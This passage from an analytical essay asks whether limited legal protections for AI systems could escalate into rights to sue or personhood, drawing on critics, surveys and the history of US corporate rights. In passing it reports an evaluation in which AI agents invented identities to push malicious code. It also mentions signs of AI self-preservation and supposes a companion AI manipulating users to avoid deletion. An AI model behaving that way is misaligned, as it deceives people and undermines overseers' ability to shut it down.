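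Suppose refusing a limited protection for AI systems caused a backlash that raised the probability of lawsuits from 0.03 to 0.06. The probability with the protection is still 0.048, so passing it would make lawsuits less likely than refusing it. The legislator who fears lawsuits would then have a reason to vote for the protection, even if she saw no other benefit in it. Volokh doesn't estimate how often refusals backfire, and people on the losing side of a vote have an obvious motive to predict a backlash.

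Even without a backlash, people lose something useful when most of them want the first step and reject it only because they fear the next one. Volokh calls this the slippery-slope inefficiency and suggests preventing it by making the next step harder to take. For instance, a constitutional right to own guns could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. Reason's *Slippery Slope June*, a later reissue of Volokh's article, notes that the US Supreme Court has since held confiscation unconstitutional, in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). It adds that the decision was 5–4 and that a later court might overrule it.

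A weaker barrier can still help. When Volokh defended red-light cameras, readers warned him that drivers would wear disguises, creating pressure to fine the car's owner regardless of who was driving. He suggests that the law allowing the cameras could also prohibit such fines. A later legislature could repeal the prohibition, but only by openly breaking a political bargain. In the AI example, if a barrier halved the probability of lawsuits both with and without the first protection, the increase caused by that protection would fall from 0.018 to 0.009. The loss would then have to be about 111 times the benefit.

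### A five-part test

Someone who opposes a first step because of where it might lead should be able to do the following:

1. **Name the steps.** Say which legislature, court or agency would have to do what, and in what order. "One thing will lead to another" gives nobody anything to check.
2. **Give a mechanism for each step.** A mechanism that explains why a legislature would pass a second protection may not explain why a court would let an AI system enforce it.
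3. **Estimate the baseline.** Consider how likely the outcome would be if the first step failed, including by routes that are already open.
4. **Look for stopping points.** Ask who could remove each barrier and what they would gain by doing so. A barrier that a simple majority can repeal is useful mainly while that majority wants to keep it.
5. **Count the cost of refusing.** Include both the benefit of the first step and any backlash against the refusal.

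## Why do critics expect limited AI rights to grow?

Critics expect AI rights to grow mainly because AI systems, unlike animals, could campaign for more rights themselves. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper released on 2 December. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They conclude that "almost any rights granted to AI" would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans.

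Hoel and Aguirre think AI systems would deserve the kind of personhood humans have only if they had a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes feelings such as happiness and suffering. They doubt that today's neural networks are conscious. Even if the networks are, they think it is the wrong kind of consciousness, especially now that many systems work as swarms of agents.

They expect the slide to begin with juristic personhood, the kind that companies have, which doesn't depend on consciousness. Hoel (2026) summarises the steps in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*. People find it far easier to see an AI system as human than to see a company that way. AI systems can argue for their own rights and, unlike humans, can be copied. If AI systems are given almost any rights, Hoel expects some systems to "ratchet toward full natural-type personhood", even if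 they don't deserve it. He sees companies run by AI as a shortcut, because they would come with the rights that companies already have.

In *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for FLI, Brakel (2026) separates "thin" personhood from the "thick" kind that human citizens have. Thin personhood already includes the ability to sue, so a legislature that gave it to AI systems would let them sue immediately, without any further expansion of their rights. To apply the slippery-slope objection to limited protections, critics have to start with something smaller, such as ninety days' notice before deletion, and explain how that would lead to a lawsuit.

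The table matches the steps critics describe to the mechanisms in the previous section. The last column matters because anything that would happen without a limited protection is not an effect of that protection.

| Claimed step | Mechanism | Could it happen without a limited protection? |
|---|---|---|
| People come to see AI systems as persons | Changed attitudes | Yes |
| AI systems argue for more rights | Changed attitudes | Yes |
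| AI systems use the rights they hold to win more | Shift in political power | No, and they would need rights they can use, such as owning money |
| Copies multiply the number of right-holders | Shift in political power | No, and it matters most if they can vote |
| Judges extend existing rights by analogy | Precedent | Yes, from cases about companies and animals |
| Companies promote AI rights to protect themselves | Shift in political power | Yes |

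### Seeing a person in the software

There is good evidence that people become attached to AI systems and object to how companies treat them. Brakel describes the "Save 4o" campaign of early 2026, when OpenAI was replacing its 4o model with newer ones. Some campaigners called the replacement cruel and a violation of the model's rights. More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic had retired.

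Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted something like this in an August 2025 essay. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Suleyman worries that people will believe in "the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" so strongly that they will call for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants developers to build systems that show as few signs of consciousness as possible.

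Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, explain how the belief that AI is conscious could turn into a legal demand. If an AI system has feelings, deliberately making it suffer looks like cruelty. If it has preferences, overriding them looks like coercion, and if it is conscious, turning it off may look like killing. They think scientific tests can never settle whether a system is conscious, so society should choose not to treat AI as conscious to protect human rights.

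Naaman and Pasquale cite Anthropic's recent ban on abusive behaviour towards its models as an early sign of this trend. The ban is a company rule for users and doesn't let a model sue anyone, but it shows that a developer may restrict how people treat AI systems before any legislature does.

The attachment in these examples developed without any legal protection for AI, so legal protection can't have caused it. A law could still strengthen such attachment if people took a ban on cruelty as evidence that AI systems can suffer, but neither the campaign nor the funeral shows whether this would happen.

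Suleyman might change his mind about AI rights. Landymore reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (November 2026) that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. By that standard, some growth in support for AI rights could be justified and wouldn't count as a slippery slope.

### An AI system that argues its own case

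The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the debate over AI rights will differ from the one over animal welfare because AI systems will take part in it. 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his comments on a podcast from *The Economist* in August. Harari expects AI systems to know about the debate and manipulate it. He is especially worried about AI companions, which can spend hours a day learning about a user's life and what affects their emotions.

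The same report mentions a July 2026 evaluation by the United Kingdom's AI safety institute. Agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI invented identities and tried to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. The agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tasks, so the result shows that they will manipulate people to achieve an assigned goal, but not that they want rights.

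AI systems can argue for rights whether or not they already have any. The Moltbook agents complained about unpaid overtime without any labour law to rely on, although humans had shaped many of those posts. An AI companion could still tell a lonely user that it is afraid of being deleted, even if lawmakers refused to pass a limited protection.

A protection might make such arguments more effective, though. An assistant could point out that the legislature already accepts that deletion might harm it. A ninety-day notice period would also give the assistant time to change the subscriber's mind, if she kept talking to it.

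Developers probably have more influence than legislatures over whether AI systems make these arguments. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people may take this as evidence about its inner life. Suleyman calls this reasoning circular, and he fears that a system trained to think it may have rights will be much harder to control.

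He gives the example of Claude Opus 3. After retiring the model, Anthropic held a "retirement interview" to ask about its preferences. The model said it would like to continue sharing its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic set up a blog for it. No law required Anthropic to ask, and the model gained no right to keep the blog, so if this is the start of a slope, it started with a developer's own decisions about its model.

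An AI system might also try to persuade a judge. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes the former federal judge Katherine Forrest, who imagines an AI that "convinces a user or a court that it can think and is unhappy". Forrest expects difficult questions about rights once a significant number of people can no longer deny that sentient AI exists. But a judge who found the AI convincing would still need a legal basis for hearing its case. Persuading voters and legislators therefore seems more likely to work, since they can change the law.

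### Using rights to win more rights

Hoel and Aguirre divide the rights of natural persons into powers, such as voting and owning property, and protections, such as those against torture. Their ratchet depends mostly on powers. An AI system that owned money could pay lobbyists or fund a campaign for further rights. An assistant whose only right was to ninety days' notice would have no money or vote. At most, the protection would let it stay in contact with people who might campaign for it.

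Harari's warning about personhood is also about the powers AI systems would gain. HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, a video reading of his statement, lists what he expects millions of AI agents to do as legal persons, including buying property, donating to politicians and filing lawsuits. Companies can already do all of this, but they have humans on their boards, and Harari expects nobody to supervise the agents. His argument is a serious one against legal personhood for AI systems, but it is much weaker against a rule that only restricts what humans may do to them.

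Brakel describes one way a single power could lead to others. He expects AI systems with free-speech rights to challenge even modest safeguards, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and thinks some of these challenges might succeed. The defendant would usually be a government, not the system's owner. But to hear the case, a court would have to accept that an AI system can have capacity and standing. Lawyers could then cite the ruling to support an assistant's lawsuit against the business that runs it.

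Political rights for AI are especially dangerous because AI systems can be copied. Hoel points out that AI systems with the vote would soon outnumber human voters, and Brakel argues that "one person, one vote" only works if nobody can mass-produce persons. These arguments explain why letting AI systems vote would be bad, but they don't show that limited protections would lead to it. People can already set up large numbers of companies, and the law deals with this by not letting companies vote. Legislators would have a strong reason to treat AI systems the same way, because few of them would want millions of copies of one model voting alongside people.

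Some prominent critics object to AI rights without arguing that limited rights would grow. NDTV's *AI Self-Preservation?* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes legal rights for AI because some systems show early signs of self-preservation and humans must be able to shut them down. Brakel quotes Max Tegmark, FLI's founder and chairman, who calls granting robots rights "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". If a right against shutdown would be dangerous by itself, granting it would be a mistake even if no further rights followed. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights.

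Tegmark, Aguirre and Brakel all work for FLI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

### Reasoning by analogy

Courts could also expand limited AI rights. Ehrett, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, starts from the idea that law develops by analogy. He identifies two lines of American cases that lawyers could use to argue for AI personhood, one on corporate rights and the other on intelligent animals.

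Lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, arguing that chimpanzees are self-aware, communicate, pursue goals and have a sense of morality. Ehrett thinks that modern language models appear to have many of the same properties, so a lawyer could reuse the argument. The argument failed for the chimpanzees, partly because an appeals court held that their abilities didn't make them capable of bearing legal duties.

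Lawyers can already cite both lines of cases, even if legislatures never protect AI systems. A statute protecting them would be a closer precedent because it would be about AI. If the statute gave an assistant a right to notice, rather than only making early deletion an offence, a lawyer could also argue that the right is meaningless unless someone can enforce it.

Some people who are more open to AI personhood accept part of the slippery-slope argument. The Future of Citizenship newsletter article *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* criticises such bans, but agrees with their supporters that corporate-style legal personality could "open the door" to human-like status. It also describes legal personality as a fiction that courts can take away at any time. The concession is useful because it comes from an opponent of bans, but it concerns legal personality, which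 is a much larger first step than a notice period.

In 2017 the European Parliament went further and suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, says hundreds of experts signed an open letter condemning the resolution. Ehrett notes that the idea has not returned in later resolutions. A proposal about AI personhood can therefore unite its opponents, but since Europe never adopted the status, we can't learn from this case what would have followed.

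### Companies with something to gain

Critics also worry that companies will promote rights for machines to protect themselves. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI companies describe the same chatbot output in two incompatible ways. They call it protected speech when a state or a plaintiff tries to hold them accountable for it, but when it causes harm, they blame the machine or the user, or argue that no sensible person would have relied on it.

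Schneier's main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law didn't apply because Character.AI was a service.

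In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument and let the case continue. She was ruling on a request for dismissal before trial, and she didn't settle whether a chatbot's output can ever count as protected speech. She also didn't decide whether a chatbot can have rights of its own, because the company had relied on its users' rights.

Ehrett nevertheless sees the company's defence as a step towards AI personhood. The company's lawyers wrote that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers", and cited the speech rights of corporations. On one reading, the chatbot's words are the company's own speech, and Ehrett considers this perhaps the most straightforward route to AI personhood in practice. If that argument succeeded, though, the company would hold the right and could use it against regulators, while the chatbot would gain nothing it could use against the company.

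A company may also want an AI system to take the blame. Schneier mentions that Air Canada tried this before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, arguing that the chatbot on its customer-service site was legally distinct from the airline and had to answer for its own conduct. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Brakel fears that personhood would make this kind of defence work. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong.

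Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the best comparison for robot rights is corporate rights. They think corporate rights have mainly weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters, and they warn that robot rights could similarly protect the AI industry from legal accountability.

There is solid evidence that companies use these arguments, and they have the money to keep using them. But it isn't clear that they would want AI systems to be able to sue their owners. A developer would have reason to support letting people sue an AI system instead of the developer, but to oppose letting the system sue the developer. The danger is that the law usually lets companies both sue and be sued, so a legislature that copied company law to let people sue AI systems might also let AI systems sue.

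### What the public would grant

Surveys can show whether people who support a modest protection also support a right to sue. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,270 online participants about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. These included the right to sue and be sued, as well as rights to own assets, make contracts, and have free speech, privacy, life and protection from cruel treatment.

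Participants opposed 10 of the 11 rights, including the right to sue and be sued, but supported the other, protection from cruelty. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the study with 164 people chosen to represent the US population.

People can therefore support a ban on cruelty without wanting AI systems to bring claims in court. One possible reason is that a ban can be justified even if AI systems have no interests. Lima and colleagues took the idea from Kate Darling, who argued that cruelty to social robots could make people crueller to each other. Someone who supports a ban for this reason doesn't have to give the robot a claim against its owner.

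However, participants' views were easy to change. After a few minutes with information meant to correct common misconceptions, they became more favourable towards all ten rights they had first rejected. The most effective information was a list of non-human entities that have legal rights. Some versions of the information moved participants close to neutral on free speech and copyright.

This result supports the idea that existing law affects what people will accept next. It supports the slippery-slope objection less than it seems to, because those examples already existed and people can learn about them even if AI systems never receive any protection. The effect was also measured immediately, so it may not last.

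Participants were also more supportive of certain rights when the statement was worded as a limit on humans, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs". Legislators might therefore find it easier to pass protections that don't mention rights.

These answers date from before chatbots became part of everyday life. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters by the Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, in which 77% agreed that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But in an earlier poll by the Sentience Institute, which supports moral rights for all sentient beings, nearly four in ten American adults backed legal rights for a sentient AI system.

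The two polls don't necessarily conflict, because the Sentience Institute asked people to suppose that the system was sentient. The gap suggests that support for AI rights could rise considerably if more people believed that AI systems have feelings. A limited protection might encourage that belief, but a more convincing chatbot might too.

None of these results shows whether protecting AI systems from cruelty would make people more willing to let them sue. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample that the law already bans cruelty to AI systems, then asking everyone whether an AI system should be able to sue its owner. Similar answers from the two halves would count against the claim that a first protection changes attitudes, at least in the short term.

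## Did the limited rights given to corporations stay limited?

The rights of American corporations did not stay limited. Corporations started with the powers they needed to do business, and over two centuries the Supreme Court also gave them constitutional rights, including a right to spend money on elections. However, some limits have held for more than a century. Corporations could sue from the start, so their history is better evidence of the effects of a power to sue than of what leads to it.

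### From a bank's silver to political speech

In the early 1800s Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a private company with a federal charter. The bank refused to pay, and state officials took about $2,000 in silver. The bank's charter let it sue, and it chose federal court, where it expected a friendlier hearing. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, so the question in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809) was whether a corporation could use a rule written for citizens. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation was certainly not a citizen. He let the case proceed anyway because the bank's members were citizens and the Court could treat the suit as theirs.

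In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the college's trustees challenged New Hampshire's rewriting of its royal charter to bring it under state control. They argued that this broke the constitutional rule against states impairing contracts. The Court agreed that a charter was a contract. Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the properties its charter gave it. But donors had relied on the charter's terms, and a later legislature could not change them at will. Business corporations had charters too, so they gained the same protection. Justice Joseph Story added that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and many states then did so.

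The Court gave almost no reasoning for the next expansion. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the abolition of slavery, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. California let individuals, but not railroads, deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property, and the Southern Pacific Railroad argued that it was a person suffering discrimination. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Court ruled for the railroad on the much narrower ground that the state had wrongly included fences in the assessment. But the court reporter's summary recorded a remark by Chief Justice Morrison Waite that all the justices thought the amendment covered corporations. Such summaries have no legal force, yet within three years the Court was citing the case as if it had decided the question.

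For a while the Court tried to limit these rights to property. In *Western Turf Association v. Greenberg* (1907) it held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belonged to natural persons. But in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936) it extended freedom of the press to newspaper companies. Louisiana, then dominated by Senator Huey Long, had put a special tax on its larger newspapers, most of which opposed him, and the Court struck the tax down as an attack on that freedom. The result is hard to object to, because a free press would mean little if a state could punish any newspaper that had incorporated. But the decision also removed the simplest reason for denying other companies a right to speak, which was that they were corporations.

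Other companies claimed that right in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on referendums that did not materially affect their business. Under the statute, a referendum on taxing individuals' income never counted as materially affecting a company's business. Two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against such a tax. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a 5–4 majority, asked whether the First Amendment protects this kind of speech, rather than whether corporations have the same speech rights as people. He concluded that the ban was unconstitutional because voters benefit from hearing arguments about a tax, whoever makes them.

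Powell's reasoning is the easiest in these cases to apply to AI, because it depends on the listener and the message. Character.AI relied on a version of it in the free-speech defence of its chatbot.

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, which a nonprofit corporation wanted to offer on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate during that period. The justices could have decided only whether the law covered this film, but they asked the parties to argue whether the government may restrict political spending because the spender is a corporation. They held 5–4 that it may not, overruling *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*, a 1990 decision that had allowed such restrictions. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion described corporations as associations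 of citizens, which recalls Marshall's approach in 1809. Corporations and unions still may not donate directly to campaigns (Kelleher, 2026, *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*).

The last case concerned a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which restricts the federal government's power to burden "a person's" exercise of religion. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to four of the contraceptives that federal rules required its health plan to cover. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Court held that a business corporation owned by a few people could be a "person" under the act, partly because a general federal definition says that "person" includes corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. Justice Samuel Alito explained that the purpose of extending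 rights to corporations is to protect the people behind them. Congress had not mentioned business corporations in the act, so the ruling depended largely on the broad default meaning of "person". A legislature drafting a protection for AI could avoid this problem by stating who may claim it.

### Who drove the growth?

The legal scholar Adam Winkler argues in *We the Corporations* (2018) that American businesses won their rights mainly by going to court. The *Deveaux* decision came almost half a century before *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court denied that Black Americans could be citizens. Winkler also cites a count of the Fourteenth Amendment cases that the Court decided between 1868 and 1912, which found that 312 concerned the rights of corporations and 28 those of African Americans.

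Legislatures usually opposed the corporations. Georgia taxed the bank, New Hampshire took over the college, California taxed the railroad more heavily, and Massachusetts and Congress restricted political spending. Legislators did help corporations by making incorporation easy and defining "person" broadly, but they rarely voted to give them the constitutional rights that courts later recognised.

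Litigants also shaped what the judges believed. Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had helped draft the Fourteenth Amendment, represented Southern Pacific in an earlier version of the tax dispute. He told the Court that the drafters had chosen the word "person" partly to protect companies, and produced an unpublished journal as evidence. Winkler concludes that Conkling misled the justices and that the journal did not support his claim.

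Winkler also found that treating a corporation as a person separate from its members has often limited its rights, because a separate artificial being has no conscience or political opinions of its own. This complicates the usual complaint about "corporate personhood". Corporations tended to win when judges looked past the entity to the humans who had formed it, as in *Deveaux*, *Citizens United* and *Hobby Lobby*. An AI system has no members, but it does have a developer and users. A court might recognise their own rights, as Character.AI asked a court to do for its users.

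Before these companies won any constitutional right, they could already sue, had money to pay lawyers, and had a financial reason to keep suing. An AI assistant protected only by a ninety-day notice rule would have none of these advantages. Only a human or company with standing of their own could try to extend the rule through the courts.

### The limits that held

Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a federal grand jury investigating the tobacco industry demanded documents from Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that made liquorice paste for tobacco. Hale refused, arguing in part that the papers might incriminate the company. The Supreme Court held that a company can't claim the Fifth Amendment privilege, because a state that grants a charter keeps the power to investigate whether the company has abused that charter. In the same decision,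 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment does protect companies against unreasonable searches, and that the grand jury's demand was too broad.

Eighty-two years later, Randy Braswell challenged that limit. He controlled two small companies and argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled against him 5–4 in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Because he held the records as the companies' representative, he had to produce them, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had done so. The majority worried that a different rule would badly damage the government's efforts to prosecute white-collar crime. The limit has probably lasted because almost any investigation of a company depends on its records.

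In *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T* (2011), a year after *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court with mostly the same justices ruled that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. A trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors had used the act to request documents that the company had given to investigators. The act exempts law enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy", and it defines "person" to include corporations. AT&T argued that "personal" must therefore include them too. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that adjectives often differ in meaning from their related nouns, as "corny" has little to do with corn, and that people use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related.

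Corporations also cannot vote in ordinary elections. American voting rights generally belong to citizens, and in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Court refused to treat corporations as "citizens" under a constitutional clause that protects citizens' privileges, so a corporation can't get the vote by persuading a judge that it is a "person". Some special-purpose bodies are exceptions. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Court allowed a California water district to give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land, and one farming corporation had enough votes to choose most of the board. The exception has not spread to elections for legislatures, whose members would be giving away their own voters' power if they extended it.

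| Limit | What has supported it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No privilege against self-incrimination | Investigators' need for company records | The Supreme Court, or Congress by statute |
| No "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act | The ordinary meaning of a word | Congress |
| No vote in ordinary elections | Laws that refer to citizens, and the self-interest of voters and legislators | Legislatures or voters, depending on the state |

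None of these limits depended on a sharp distinction between persons and things. The property-only rule of 1907 looked more principled than any of them, but it lasted less than thirty years because a sympathetic litigant had a good argument against it and nobody needed it for any particular purpose.

In 2020 a small construction company in Quebec argued that a mandatory fine of about C$30,000 was cruel and unusual. Canada's Supreme Court held that only human beings can claim protection against cruel punishment, because cruelty involves pain and suffering that a company can't feel. A company can therefore sue but has no right to be free from cruelty. Participants in Lima's survey wanted roughly the reverse for AI systems, with protection from cruelty but no power to sue.

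### When a company sues its owners

Companies do sue their owners, and this is the closest existing parallel to an AI system suing its owner. The leading case began in 1892, when Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business to a new company, A. Salomon & Co. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each, and he held the other 20,001. The company also owed him £10,000 of the purchase price, secured on its assets. It failed within about a year, and because the debt to Salomon was secured, it ranked ahead of the debts to ordinary creditors.

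The liquidator, whose job was to collect the company's assets for its creditors, made a claim against Salomon in the company's name. He argued that the company was a front and Salomon should cover its debts. Two lower courts agreed. In *Salomon v. A. Salomon & Co.* (1897), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, unanimously reversed them. The company had met every requirement of the statute, so it was legally a separate person from Salomon, no matter how much he had controlled it.

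Nobody can sue himself, so a company can have a claim against its owner only because the law treats them as separate persons. In Salomon's case, this separation also protected the owner, because the debts belonged to the company alone. Critics who fear that developers would use AI personhood to avoid liability are worried about this protection, which, unlike a lawsuit by an AI system against its owner, requires no dispute between the two.

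An owner can lose billions of dollars in such a case. Grupo México, a mining group, controlled the Southern Peru Copper Corporation and sold it another mining company. A minority shareholder complained that Southern Peru had paid far too much. He brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder asserts a claim that belongs to the company, usually because those in charge won't. In 2011 a Delaware court ordered a Grupo México subsidiary to pay more than $2 billion, including interest, to Southern Peru rather than to the shareholder who had sued. The state's supreme court upheld the award the next year.

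A company's board of directors normally decides whether to sue, but once the company is insolvent, a liquidator or trustee decides instead. In the United States, a shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit must usually ask the board to act first or show why asking would be pointless, and a court can dismiss the suit if independent directors conclude that it would harm the company. In a typical provision, Hawaii's corporation law, as restated in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), lets a corporation sue its own directors or officers for exceeding the corporation's powers. It can do so directly, derivatively or through a receiver, trustee or other representative.

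Each of these routes leads to a human being. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. A shareholder may be another company, but that company has directors too. These rules exist partly because a company can't form an intention, so somebody has to form one for it and answer for the result. Whether a company run by an AI system could avoid this arrangement is a separate question.

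Humans also stand to gain from a company's claim against its owners. Salomon's liquidator acted for unpaid suppliers, and the Southern Peru award benefited the other shareholders. Neither claim depended on whether the company itself felt wronged. A guardian suing on behalf of a deleted AI assistant would claim that the assistant's own interests mattered, and company law offers no model for judging those interests.

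Someone who owns all of a solvent company and appoints its board has little reason to fear a lawsuit from it, because the directors answer to him. Claims arise when he loses that control through insolvency, a sale of the business or the presence of other shareholders. Similarly, an AI system with every legal power it needed would be unlikely to sue the business that runs it if that business chose its guardian. The risk to owners would depend heavily on who else could appoint a guardian.

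### Can a state take a power back?

Montana's voters banned corporate spending on candidates in 1912, when copper companies dominated the state's politics. After *Citizens United*, the state's supreme court upheld the ban, citing that history. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), without hearing oral argument.

The second attempt uses a different theory, under which the state declines to give corporations the power to spend money on elections, rather than forbidding them to spend it. An early draft, described in an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), revoked every power that Montana had granted to corporations, then granted back only those needed to do business, leaving out political spending. The idea relies on the reserved power that Story described in 1819.

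The supporters first proposed an amendment to the state constitution. The Montana Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in January 2026 for making more than one substantive change at once, according to KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*. They then proposed an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. Ballotpedia reports that a company that broke it would forfeit all its privileges to do business in Montana. Voters approved the initiative by 65% to 34% on 3 November.

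Opponents sued that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include several nonprofit organisations and the state Republican Party, and their complaint cites *Citizens United* 11 times. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. The state's attorney general, who would usually defend the law, will not argue for it, according to Ambarian's *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* (2026).

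Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law, Act 11, which the governor signed in May 2026. Under the act, a corporation's existence is a "conditional grant of legal status" that the state may withdraw completely at any time. From July 2027, corporations lose the power to spend money on candidates or ballot measures, but they keep fifteen other listed powers, including the power to sue and be sued. News stories and editorials are exempt from the spending ban. The whole act lapses if a final judgment blocks its application to companies from outside Hawaii, presumably because the legislature did not want to restrict only local ones.

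Two lawsuits also challenge Act 11. Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), published by a group that supports the law, listed both as awaiting a ruling in mid-November. The challengers include the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which argues that the act bans political speech that the First Amendment protects. The subheading of Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) similarly says that the law "reclassifies" corporate political speech as a power the state can revoke.

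Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, developed the theory behind both laws. He told The Free Speech Center's reporter that no case has required a state to give corporations the power to spend in politics. He may be right, but the challengers seem to have the easier argument. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy rejected the idea that a state can make corporations give up speech rights in return for advantages such as limited liability. Justice William Rehnquist had defended a view close to Moore's in *Bellotti*, but he was in dissent, and lower courts have to follow the majority. Lacking the power to buy an advertisement is also much the same as a ban for a company that wants to buy one.

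Rights that come from a statute are easier to withdraw, at least in principle. Congress could have reversed the *Hobby Lobby* decision on contraceptives by amending the law. In July 2014 a bill to do so won 56 votes in the Senate, a majority, but it needed 60 to overcome a procedural block. A limited protection for AI systems would also begin as a statute. Legislators could repeal it by an ordinary vote, though a minority might be able to block the repeal.

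### A warning or a model?

Critics of AI rights often treat this history as a warning. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that technology investors now want to do the same with robots. Ehrett writes that corporate charters in the founding period strictly defined what corporations could do, but that the courts eventually extended First Amendment rights to corporations "across-the-board".

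The warning has force. Nobody who read *Deveaux* in 1809 could have predicted *Hobby Lobby*, and most of the expansion of corporate rights came from judges whom voters couldn't remove. The justification also changed, from the rights of a company's members to the interests of its listeners. Someone could have accepted each step for the reason given at the time and still opposed the result. Montana's voters opposed it by almost two to one, and they may not be able to undo it.

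On the opposite reading, the law can grant rights one at a time, as the bundle theory of personhood predicts. *Hale* gave corporations Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches but denied them the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. AT&T lost unanimously at a time when the Court was unusually favourable to corporate speech. These limits have survived well-funded opponents with strong reasons to attack them, and they are evidence against the claim that once something counts as a person, its remaining rights will follow.

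Neither reading lets us estimate a probability. The famous cases became famous because they changed the law, so counting them would exaggerate how often corporations win. The comparison also draws mostly on American law, and courts elsewhere have set different limits on corporate rights.

For AI, the rights granted at the start matter more than the total that corporations eventually gained. If a legislature let AI systems own property and sue, they would have the rights that corporations had in 1809, and the two centuries since are a good reason to expect further claims. Under a ninety-day notice rule enforced by a regulator, developers and the businesses that run assistants, rather than the AI systems, would have the lawyers, money and standing to sue. Because the rule would cost them something, they would probably go to court to get rid of it, as the Bank of the United States did when Georgia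 taxed it.

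## Could an AI system gain the power to sue by running a company?

An AI system might gain this power, because American business law may already let someone create a company, put software in charge of it and leave. The software would then decide whether the company sues. The company would be the legal person, so the software would need no rights of its own.

Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but the founder could avoid that rule by forming a limited liability company (LLC), which doesn't need a board. An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. Like a corporation, an LLC shields its owners from its debts.

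### A company with no members

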